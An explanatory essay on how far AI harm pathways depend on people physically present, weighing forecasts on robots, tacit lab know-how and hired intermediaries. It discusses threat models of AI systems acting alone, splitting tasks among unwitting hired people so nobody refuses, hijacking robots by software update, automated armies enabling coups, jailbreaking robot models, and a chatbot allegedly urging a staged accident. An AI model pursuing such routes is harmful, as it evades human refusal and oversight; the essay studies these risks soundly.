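# Physical-presence steps in AI harm pathways, and how long they will need people

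## What counts as a physical-presence step, and who supplies the body

A physical-presence step is one that only something acting on matter at a particular place can complete. Examples include carrying a crate up a staircase, measuring out a sample at a laboratory bench, bolting a machine to a floor, and taking a parcel from a courier. An artificial intelligence (AI) system running on computers in a data centre can write instructions for all of these, order the parts and pay the bill, but it has no body to carry out the steps.

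This matters to people who study how AI could contribute to serious harm, because many of the routes they worry about pass through a laboratory, a warehouse or a machine room. In a call for research on robotics, the funder Coefficient Giving says that physical routes to harm currently run mostly through humans, that the most dangerous ones need several people to go along, and that the lack of hands holds back even very capable AI systems. The call gives little evidence for this premise, and analysts disagree about how long it will stay true. Some expect on-site work to be the last thing AI needs people for. Others expect laboratory automation and robots to take it over, and a third group thinks the question matters little, since software can hire or deceive people.

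### Pathways and bottlenecks

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps from an intention or a malfunction to actual harm, so the term covers both deliberate attacks and accidents. Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long mapped such sequences, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the practice to AI. It calls the source of a risk a hazard, and the causal chain of events from a hazard to a harm a scenario. A well-formed scenario includes what starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow (including what people do) and the barriers that might stop it. When the chain includes an adversary who means to cause harm, the paper uses the term threat modelling. Terms vary between authors, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes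 that risk modelling has no universally accepted definition.

A bottleneck is the step whose difficulty limits the whole pathway, however easy the other steps become. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper on the American economy, uses a similar idea. It treats tasks as "weak links", so even unlimited output of every other task cannot raise total output above that of the weakest one. The model also distinguishes substitution within a task from substitution between tasks, which discussions of automation tend to conflate. A firm can use either a machine or a worker for a given task, and picks whichever is cheaper, but plenty of one task's output cannot make up for a shortage of another's.

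An AI system can get past a step that needs a body in two ways. In substitution, a machine does the step. Otherwise an intermediary does it, meaning a person who acts on behalf of the AI system or its user. An unwitting intermediary is one who does not know what the step is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision) can, by hiring a person, gain the use of whatever that person can physically do, such as driving a car or moving an object. An intermediary might refuse, ask a question or go to the police, and substitution removes that possibility.

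### One server, four kinds of work

Suppose a small firm wants to install a server, a computer that runs programs for other machines, in a rented room. An AI agent can compare models, place the order, pay, book a delivery slot and prepare the settings. But a person has to drive the server across the city, and someone at the door has to give a name that matches the order and sign for it. Someone also has to carry it upstairs, slide it into a rack, adjust the rails if they don't fit, connect the cables and press the power button. After that, the agent can log in from anywhere and may not need anyone in the room until a part such as a fan fails.

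Every step after the purchase needs someone physically present, but the driver, the person who signs and the person with the screwdriver contribute quite different things. The table compares their work with bench work, which the server example does not involve but which matters a great deal in biological and chemical pathways. The entries are rough characterisations of ordinary practice, not measurements.

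| Kind of step | Skill | Location | Legal identity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench work | Often high, and partly tacit knowledge | A room with the right equipment | Usually an institution's, for access and supplies | Frequent: has the sample spoiled, does the reading make sense? |
| Transport | Common: driving, lifting | The whole route and both ends of it | A driving licence; a permit for some goods | Occasional: a closed road, a wrong address |
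| Installation | From plugging in a cable to a licensed trade | The one site where the machine will stand | Permission to enter; sometimes a trade licence | Frequent wherever the site differs from the plan |
| Receiving deliveries | Very little | The stated address at the stated time | Often the main requirement: a name, a signature | Little, unless something is damaged or missing |

"It needs a body" therefore covers several requirements, and one could be removed while others remain. A self-driving van could make the drive but still have nobody to climb the stairs. A robot arm could do the bench work while the supplier still asked for a named account holder. A courier firm could stop collecting signatures next month, without any advance in robotics, and that would remove most of what makes receiving a parcel hard for software. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of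 AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) list five reasons agents turn back to people, only one of which is physical: missing information, approval of something irreversible, credentials, physical manipulation, and accepting responsibility for a judgement the system cannot make.

A step can require a person on site even when the work is easy. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes on AI and robotics, gives an example in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine. When a robot does 99% of the work there, a person must still be on hand for the remaining 1%, even if that part is trivial.

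### Presence, skill and knowledge of the purpose

People who argue over whether AI "needs humans" are often answering different questions: whether a step needs a person at all, whether that person must be skilled, and whether that person must know what the step is for.

Installing a server takes a person in most buildings, but that person needs hardly any skill. A novice can seat the server in a rack by following spoken instructions, and the courier never learns what the machine will run. It is much less clear how much skill bench work needs, because that depends on how far good advice can replace tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to write down. Cotra asks how many humans a population of AI systems would need, and whether those humans would need expertise or could simply follow the AI's directions. Lee thinks that people wearing cameras and earpieces,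 doing exactly as an AI model told them, could in principle keep a society running for a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. This is one journalist's forecast, but it shows how the need for expertise could disappear years before the need for a person.

Knowledge of the purpose matters for a different reason, because each person who understands the plan might refuse to take part. Coefficient Giving remarks that the most dangerous actions need several people to go along, but this is reassuring only to the extent that those people can tell what they are helping with. If ten people each see only one ordinary errand, there may be no chance that any of them refuses.

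The claim that physical-presence steps will need people longest is a ranking of human roles by how hard they are to replace, with on-site work near the hard end, above research, planning, writing and code. It does not imply that any role is irreplaceable. Someone can hold it and still expect robots to do every physical-presence step within twenty years.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a stronger claim, offering a proof that some human labour will always remain under stated conditions. The proof concerns a physical task that economic growth cannot do without. Let L be the human labour that an efficient economy would keep assigning to the task, α the computing power needed to replace one unit of that labour, and Qmax the most computing power the economy will ever have. If α × L is greater than Qmax, machines can never take over the task completely, because doing so would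 take more computing power than the economy will ever have. The proof assumes that computing power stops growing before it can cover the task, a premise the ranking does not need.

However, the ranking is plausible only for steps in places that nobody has prepared for a robot, and it is false for physical work in general. Jones and Tonetti count spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants among the jobs that have passed from workers to industrial robots, and this happened long before software could write a working program on request. Those plants were arranged around the machine, and the same part arrived in the same position every time. A robot would not have those conditions on the stairs of a stranger's building, or when installing equipment in a rack whose rails do not fit.

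### Misuse and an AI system acting alone

Who supplies the body depends on who is behind the pathway. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include a possible loss of control, which ASIS International, a security professionals' association, summarises as a hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control.

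In misuse, the malicious user can be physically present wherever the pathway requires, and already has a legal name and an address that can receive parcels. The AI system contributes advice. The user may still lack the necessary skill, so skill is the main question, and a study of whether novices succeed at laboratory work bears on it directly.

An AI system acting on its own has no body, legal name or address. Holden Karnofsky, in his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compares a large population of such systems to a huge and fast-growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a group. But its members would have to control a machine or find a person to act for them at every physical-presence step, such as signing for a parcel, and afterwards too if their own computers needed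 repair. When an AI acts on its own, evidence on robots and hired help therefore matters more than evidence on novices doing lab work.

The two cases can overlap. A malicious user may lack the skill for a step, or want to stay well away from it, and send somebody else. Security planners have traditionally assumed that recruiting such help is slow and risky. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that online marketplaces where software can hire people have begun to weaken that assumption.

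### What a bottleneck does to the odds

Some invented numbers make the effect of a bottleneck visible. Take a pathway with five steps, four digital and one physical. Each digital step succeeds half the time, the physical step succeeds one time in ten, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The whole pathway then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00625,

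or once in 160 attempts. Now let AI improve until every digital step is certain. The probability becomes 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, once in ten attempts, which is sixteen times more. Beyond that point further digital progress adds nothing, and only a change in the physical step can raise the figure.

The physical step caps the risk at 0.1, but the risk has still risen sixteenfold. So the physical step does limit the danger, and AI has also made the danger much worse. The physical step is the hardest single step, but at first the four digital steps together are the larger obstacle, because at 50% each they all succeed only 6.25% of the time. Perfect robots with unchanged software would multiply the original risk by ten, while perfect software with an unchanged physical step would multiply it by sixteen.

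Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, applies the same reasoning to science and technology, where he fears a shortfall in progress. He writes that if AI could automate 99% of what advancement requires, the remaining 1% could plausibly hold back the whole. He concludes that an explosion of progress could happen only if few tasks were left to people. The last few tasks matter in the same way for harm, but a cap of one in ten may be much less comforting when the outcome is a catastrophe.

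The cap also applies only to the odds of a single attempt, so it doesn't limit how many attempts are made. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates how often somebody starts down a pathway, the probability that they then complete it, and the harm that results. If ten groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 6% at the original odds and 65% with perfect digital steps. If easier planning also tempts a hundred groups to try instead of ten, the expected number of successes rises from one to ten, even though the bottleneck is unchanged. Repeated attempts by the same group are worse still, because people learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker's first hundred failures inform the next try.

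The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the steps are independent. Zhu and Cai give the general rule that an agent with probability p of succeeding on one run succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k, and they warn that it holds only if errors are independent. Real groups differ in ability, and a group that can do the bench work is probably good at the planning too. Suppose one group in ten is certain to manage the physical step and manages each of the four digital steps 90% of the time, while the other nine can never manage the physical step. The average chance of success at the physical step is still 0.1, but the pathway now succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, which is ten times the original estimate. Perfect software would then raise the risk by only about half, because the capable group already succeeds at most of the digital steps.

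Dependence can also raise the cap itself. If an AI system coaches a novice through the physical step and increases the chance of success there from 0.1 to 0.2, the cap doubles as a result of digital progress. Experiments are needed to show whether AI advice has this effect in the lab.

A cap also requires that every route to the harm go through the capped step. Fault trees, one of the tools that Touzet and colleagues review, show where a failure requires several events together and where any one of several is enough. Imagine a second route to the same harm with eight digital steps and no physical one. If each step has a 0.5 chance of success, this route succeeds 0.4% of the time, less often than the route through the physical step. At 0.9 a step, it succeeds 43% of the time, against under 7% for the other, so monitoring only the physical step would miss the more likely route. In *A.I. and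 Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because producing something takes every link in the chain, while doing damage can take the failure of just one. One of his examples is a bad actor who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system, an attack that might not require a physical step.

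## The case that these steps will long need people

In the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee debated when the world will have self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years.

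Self-sufficient AI would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories and repair whatever broke in them, so a robot that could install a server might arrive decades earlier. Lee's forecast is therefore a poor guide to when any one physical-presence step will stop needing a person. His reasons are more useful because some of them apply to a single step, though others apply only to a whole economy.

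### Hands and touch

Lee thinks the humanoid robots now on sale are far worse than people at handling objects. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the grip has to apply exactly the right force. He credits some of this to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work, at a lower price, within decades.

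Engineers got computers to transcribe speech, label images and produce text by training them on huge amounts of data, and robot companies hope to do the same with recordings of people using their hands. Brooks argues that in each of the earlier cases, engineers first put the raw signal into a form suited to human perception, using methods already developed for telephones, cameras and writing. But nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it, send it elsewhere or play it back, so the companies train largely on video, which leaves touch out.

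To show how much that omits, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, fumbles with another and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

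The match test shows that people who learned a task by touch do it badly without touch. A machine might still learn the task from other signals, as one reader of Brooks's essay objected. Brooks answered that he had no quarrel with other sensors, and that he was criticising the plan to train robots on ordinary camera footage alone, which he attributes to Tesla and Figure, two companies that build humanoids. This is much narrower than claiming that robots cannot get good hands. He also admits that the success of language models surprised him, since researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could handle language. Sceptics about touch could be making the same mistake, although the internet was full of text and holds almost no recordings of touch.

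Brooks also has a complaint about hardware, which more data would not address. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and he says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, but says roboticists are still debating this.

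Lee weakens this premise by conceding that very cheap and reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. A factory owner can make such changes, but someone who needs a robot to work unnoticed in someone else's building cannot, so clumsy hands are a bigger obstacle there.

### Wear, repair and the last 1%

Lee worries just as much about upkeep. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Even after somebody builds a humanoid with all of a person's abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. His main example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before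 the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, so it is hard to know whether the same thing would hold back humanoids.

Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoids this year, roughly Cotra's figure, and double their output every year. The total ever built passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, well inside Lee's range. Lee and Cotra disagree about whether this growth has started, because Lee does not accept today's humanoids as the working prototype, but they need not disagree much about the growth itself. The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, only about 1.6 million of the 164 million ever built would be working in the fourteenth year.

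These arguments matter for whether robots could sustain an economy, but much less for whether a robot could complete a harm pathway, which may need one robot only once. A million-dollar robot that breaks after three days lasts long enough to carry a crate upstairs. Lee concedes that an AI needing only a thousand robot bodies could use humanoids that break down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

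Brooks's warning about walking robots has a similar limit. He tells people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors put a lot of energy into keeping it upright and its legs can injure someone badly if it falls. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by 2³, or eight, so videos of people standing beside small humanoids don't show that it is safe to stand beside large ones. He expects that walking humanoids won't be certified to work among people until someone designs a safer way for them to walk. A malicious user would not wait for certification, but the lack of it keeps humanoids rare in ordinary buildings, where one on the stairs would attract attention.

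Cost is also why Lee expects people to keep some of the work even where robots do well. For most tasks, he says, a simpler robot that does 90% of the job is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and needs only a person to set a box of parts beside it. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the remainder and then expand production. People would keep that remainder because they cost less than a more capable machine, so an AI system that could find nobody willing to help might buy the machine instead.

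### Know-how that nobody has written down

Even a robot with perfect dexterity would need to know how to do the task. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Their definition of explicit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on in documents or files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether anybody could. A machine might learn a skill that was never worth writing down by watching people or asking them, but if nobody can express the skill, the machine or its user will have to practise it.

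MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the weapons, and anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them. Lee makes a similar argument about computer chips. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

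Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on that know-how, because replacing the Taiwanese worker is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her point about training exposes a weakness in the thought experiment, which removes the workers before any machine has learned from them. In practice, the two would work side by side for years. Lee accepts that firms will try to train AI this way, and says he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. But some know-how may belong to groups rather than individual workers. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne hold that scientists learn which papers to take seriously by talking in small expert circles, which language models cannot currently reach. If a chip factory depends on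 that sort of talk, training a model on each technician's job would miss some of the know-how that keeps the factory running.

In assessments of harm, this argument matters most for biology. *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera's essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing under supervision. Written instructions may call for moving a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the material, the equipment and the room, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at a basic technique. Contamination is a bigger problem than in chemistry because stray organisms multiply. Novices may fail for weeks without understanding why. Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own specialists, whose attempted biological attack harmed nobody because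 its members carried it out badly.

One group's failure cannot show how often others would fail. Olvera writes that "none of these difficulties is permanent", and even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expect AI-guided laboratory robots to make such expertise transferable eventually. Her claim is about the present, when each automated workflow still needs experts to calibrate it. A commenter who has worked with DNA calls her account "a slight exaggeration" and says that ordinary coordination and first-year university training are enough for most of the work. The commenter is anonymous and offers no data, but Olvera's evidence also comes largely from what practitioners told her.

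Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry and made an explosive. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their report, the man's notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. His case suggests that a determined person can acquire know-how without a mentor, but does not show that the work needs no know-how. His work was also chemistry, so Olvera's point about multiplying contaminants does not apply to it. Brent and McKelvey counter that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in the laboratory.

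They also report that AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on laboratory work with a virus, though this does not mean a novice following it would succeed in the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, that AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and help with troubleshooting over live video.

### Planning a machined part

Manufacturing allows a more direct check on whether AI has this kind of know-how. In April 2025, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, asked leading models for a detailed plan to cut a small brass part on a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a routine job for most machinists. He reports in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* that only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could describe the part with any reliability, identifying most of the main features in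 about one attempt in four. Even then, its plans ignored the tendency of a long, thin part to bend and vibrate under the cutting tool. It also usually proposed clamping the part over the spot where a later hole had to go.

Karvonen blamed a lack of data, since machinists do not write down every consideration behind a job. He doubted that trial and error would fill the gap cheaply, because he had caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning. That doubt is a problem for Cotra's second answer to Lee. But Karvonen also thought simulation might make progress easier than it looked, and the models he tested are now well out of date.

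*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a similar test, run in 2026 on two lathe parts. Andy, an engineer who co-founded the company Amodo and gives only his first name, marked each plan against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. He estimated that most plans scoring below 100% would not produce a usable part. The models sometimes planned the simpler part correctly but never the harder one. But in every attempt, all the models avoided a trap he had set with a metal bar too short to hold securely, which suggests some progress on the clamping problems that Karvonen saw.

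*MillBill* (2026) reports much higher scores on 100 parts machined in simulation. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left on average 94.3% of a part's surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The MillBill system, in which a smaller model makes the machining decisions and conventional software does the geometry, reached 97.4%. The same software reached 97.0% by following a standard plan without any language model, so engineers had evidently written down a good deal of shop practice as rules. But the simulation leaves out clamping, bending, vibration and tool wear, including the things Karvonen's models got most wrong. A part can also score highly despite a misplaced hole that makes it useless, because the score is an average over the surface.

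### The kind of person these steps require

Karvonen calls writing the plan one of the easiest parts of a machinist's job. Somebody still has to secure the metal in the machine. A better plan means that person needs to know less, but they are still needed. Most of Lee's argument is also about needing a person rather than an expert, since the worker who sets a box of parts beside a robot needs no training. Only the argument from tacit knowledge implies that experts are needed, and good advice from an AI system could weaken it without any advance in robotics.

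Nor does the case require a willing accomplice, because a machinist can make a bracket from a drawing without learning what it will hold.

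## The case that machines will soon take them over

Cotra expects machines to do the machinist's job, and nearly all other physical work, much sooner than Lee does. In a January 2026 newsletter post, she repeated the ten-year forecast from her debate with Lee and added that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years. She defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

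Passing this test takes deployment as well as ability, so a power grid that people still run would fail it even if AI could run the grid. Cotra doubts that the gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which faces little regulation, likes new technology and could take over the work of any supplier that automated too slowly. In a debate with Cotra, Lee offered the robotaxi company Waymo as a counterexample. Its self-driving technology basically works, he said, but it will still need years to replace most taxis because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. Cotra sets aside regulated consumer businesses such as taxi firms. However, a self-sufficient population would also need mines and power stations, whose owners may be slower to change than chip designers.

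### Brains, bodies and broad training

Thousands of humanoids already exist, and most do little useful work. Cotra leans towards blaming their "brains" rather than their bodies. If that is right, one better model could quickly be copied to every humanoid already built, making them all useful at about the same time. Better bodies would take longer, because engineers would have to design them and factories would have to build them.

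She also expects the remaining physical tasks to be automated together. Programmers automated the easier kinds of thinking one at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Then models trained on a very broad range of material became able to code, hold conversations, write essays and answer history questions, all at around the same time. She thinks physical work is still being automated one task at a time. Factory robots repeat one job, and self-driving cars cope with a great variety of things on the road but can only drive. Broadly trained general-purpose robots would then automate mining, construction and maintenance at around the same time, as language models did with writing and coding. If she is right, robots that can install equipment might arrive soon after robots that can carry it upstairs.

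Lee expects the piecemeal stage to last because specialised machines are cheaper, but he and Cotra agree on much of what to watch. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he is wrong. Cotra would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

### A route through new technology

Cotra's post describes a second route that might not need humanoids. AI systems far more capable than the best human scientists might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had invented small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She gives no probability for this, but thinks it would be hard to show that it is very unlikely.

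Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably work something out, but he finds it plausible that the invention would take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects but still have no idea how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Neither Lee nor Cotra has evidence that could settle the matter, because it depends on what a system that does not exist could discover. Even in Cotra's account, the route begins with bench work, so it would need people at the start, though perhaps far fewer than an economy does.

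### Robots that people have already bought

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. A robot is partly a computer, so someone who breaks into the computer may gain control of the moving parts. Robots often share the same flaws, so one method of attack could work on many of them. The RAND researchers add that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, could make break-ins easier to repeat at scale and then steer each captured robot to suit its surroundings.

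The worst cases need robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run such a model. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid, so far fewer of the millions of robots they cite could cause the worst harm. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and about 16 million drones, but only some 16,000 humanoids. A software update can't add hands to a robot, but drones and self-driving cars can move things, or crash, without them, so RAND's argument applies to transport well before it applies to bench work or installation.

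The RAND researchers prefer specialised robots to general ones, and suggest letting robots take updates only at authorised wired charging stations. They concede that few, if any, restrictions would avoid an economic cost, because the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

The American government acted on a similar worry in July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. One reason was that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*. The ban does not cover models already in use, according to Liu (2026) in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, so machines that an update could change remain in place, though the commission can revoke earlier approvals. The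 ban is weak evidence that the danger is close. Americans use Chinese robots almost entirely for entertainment and research, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots*, and a trade professor quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily thinks the main aim is probably to protect American manufacturers.

### Doing without persuasion

Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking founded the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI) in 2026 to build up research on the safety of robot models. In PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, they argue that an AI system pursuing a harmful goal must now convince a person to act for it. A capable robot would remove that obstacle, whether the goal came from a malicious user or from faulty training.

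Their example is a lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot, which allegedly told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. The man gave up waiting for the truck and went home. Häon and Stocking say that if a robot had been involved, the need for a human would not have prevented the harm. But the man had apparently already gone where the chatbot sent him, so the missing truck stopped him, and a robot would have had to wait for it too. They also say the behaviour grew out of a long conversation, and that they know of no evidence of current language models pursuing such goals without one.

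Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of Convergent Robotics, a new laboratory that plans to test robot models for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it, give a better example. Digital AI, they write, acts on the physical world "only through human hands", and people can refuse to take part in a coup. Anyone attempting one needs the support of thousands of soldiers, but they argue that if an army were automated enough, only a few people at the top would have to agree. The robots' advantage here is that they obey, and they might not need to be better than soldiers at anything else.

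### Whether better models make better robots

All of these arguments rest on some combination of four premises: progress in AI models carries over to robots, the robots' bodies are good enough, factories can build enough robots, and someone with harmful aims can get control of them.

The way engineers now build robot models supports the idea that progress carries over. They often start with a model that handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control until it produces movements instead of words. Häon and Stocking found that some of the original model's knowledge survives this training. Alt and colleagues are impressed that π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered.

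However, Alt and colleagues also raise the strongest objection, that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks. They credit π0.5's success partly to its training mixture, 97.6% of which was data from varied robots, images from the web and labels that people wrote by hand. A better chatbot therefore does not automatically make a better robot, because somebody also has to collect the robot's data. PAISI puts typical published success rates at 80 to 90% in controlled tests. If failures were independent, a robot that completed each action 90% of the time would complete ten in a row 35% of the time, and at 80% it would do so 11% of the time.

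The recordings also help show whether robots' bodies are good enough. If a person can do a job by steering a robot from another room, the robot's body is adequate for that job, and only its software prevents it from doing the job alone. This is the best support for Cotra's view of brains and bodies. Denain and Rivière add that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But such demonstrations cover only the jobs that somebody managed to do this way, so they don't show that simple grippers are good enough for work that depends on touch, which is where Brooks sees the difficulty. Tesla uses more complex hands on its current Optimus humanoid, each with about 50 actuators, the parts that drive its movements.

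### Whether there will be enough of them

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. According to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over nine months. The third-quarter count is about equal to Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025. Nobody has an exact figure, and counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000, the last for Chinese makers alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for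 China.

The strongest objection is that few buyers want these robots for work. Denain and Rivière call the present trend "anomalous" because most purchases are for research or marketing. According to Counterpoint, shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth in 2026, while factories and warehouses were mostly still experimenting. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, a former executive at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, calls demand a bigger problem than building the robots. But this objection depends on the robots staying clumsy. If better software made them useful, buyers would presumably appear, and the speed of manufacturing would then limit how fast the robots spread.

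Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production of humanoid robots could grow if demand surges at the end of 2027. Factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world now makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume fairly simple hands. If manufacturers widely adopted hands as complex as Optimus's, each robot might need three times as many reducers, so they could end up building fewer robots.

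The estimate leaves out superintelligent planners and robots that build robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks superintelligent AI would convert car factories and create a robot economy within months, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. Denain and Rivière say Ford took eight to ten months to convert one large plant from petrol to electric vehicles. At that pace, converting even the first factories would take most of a year.

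### Whether harmful actors could get control

The claim that people will have access to robots is easiest to defend when they can buy one. Four-legged models now start at about $1,600. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial robots also inherit the weaknesses of language models, including jailbreaking, where a user words a request to get round the safety training. PAISI adds that robot makers have good reason to run models on the robot itself, to avoid delays and lost connections. That would make it harder for them to stop an owner from altering the model or a hacker from taking it over.

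The location of the robots is a more serious obstacle. Someone who hijacks a robot in an amusement park controls a machine that is still in the park, with staff around it. There may also be a trade-off between a model's capability and its freedom from supervision. The most capable models run on their developers' servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, while a model small enough to fit inside a robot will probably be less capable. Supervision is not reliable, though. PAISI cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material when a user asked it to.

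### One robot or a workforce

Cotra's forecast is about having enough robots to replace a workforce, but a harm pathway may need only one robot for one step, and thousands of humanoids already exist. Reliability also matters less for a single step. If a robot succeeds at a step 80% of the time, and failing does no damage and does not make the next attempt harder, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding within three tries. A factory that performed a thousand such steps a day would have to deal with about 200 first-try failures.

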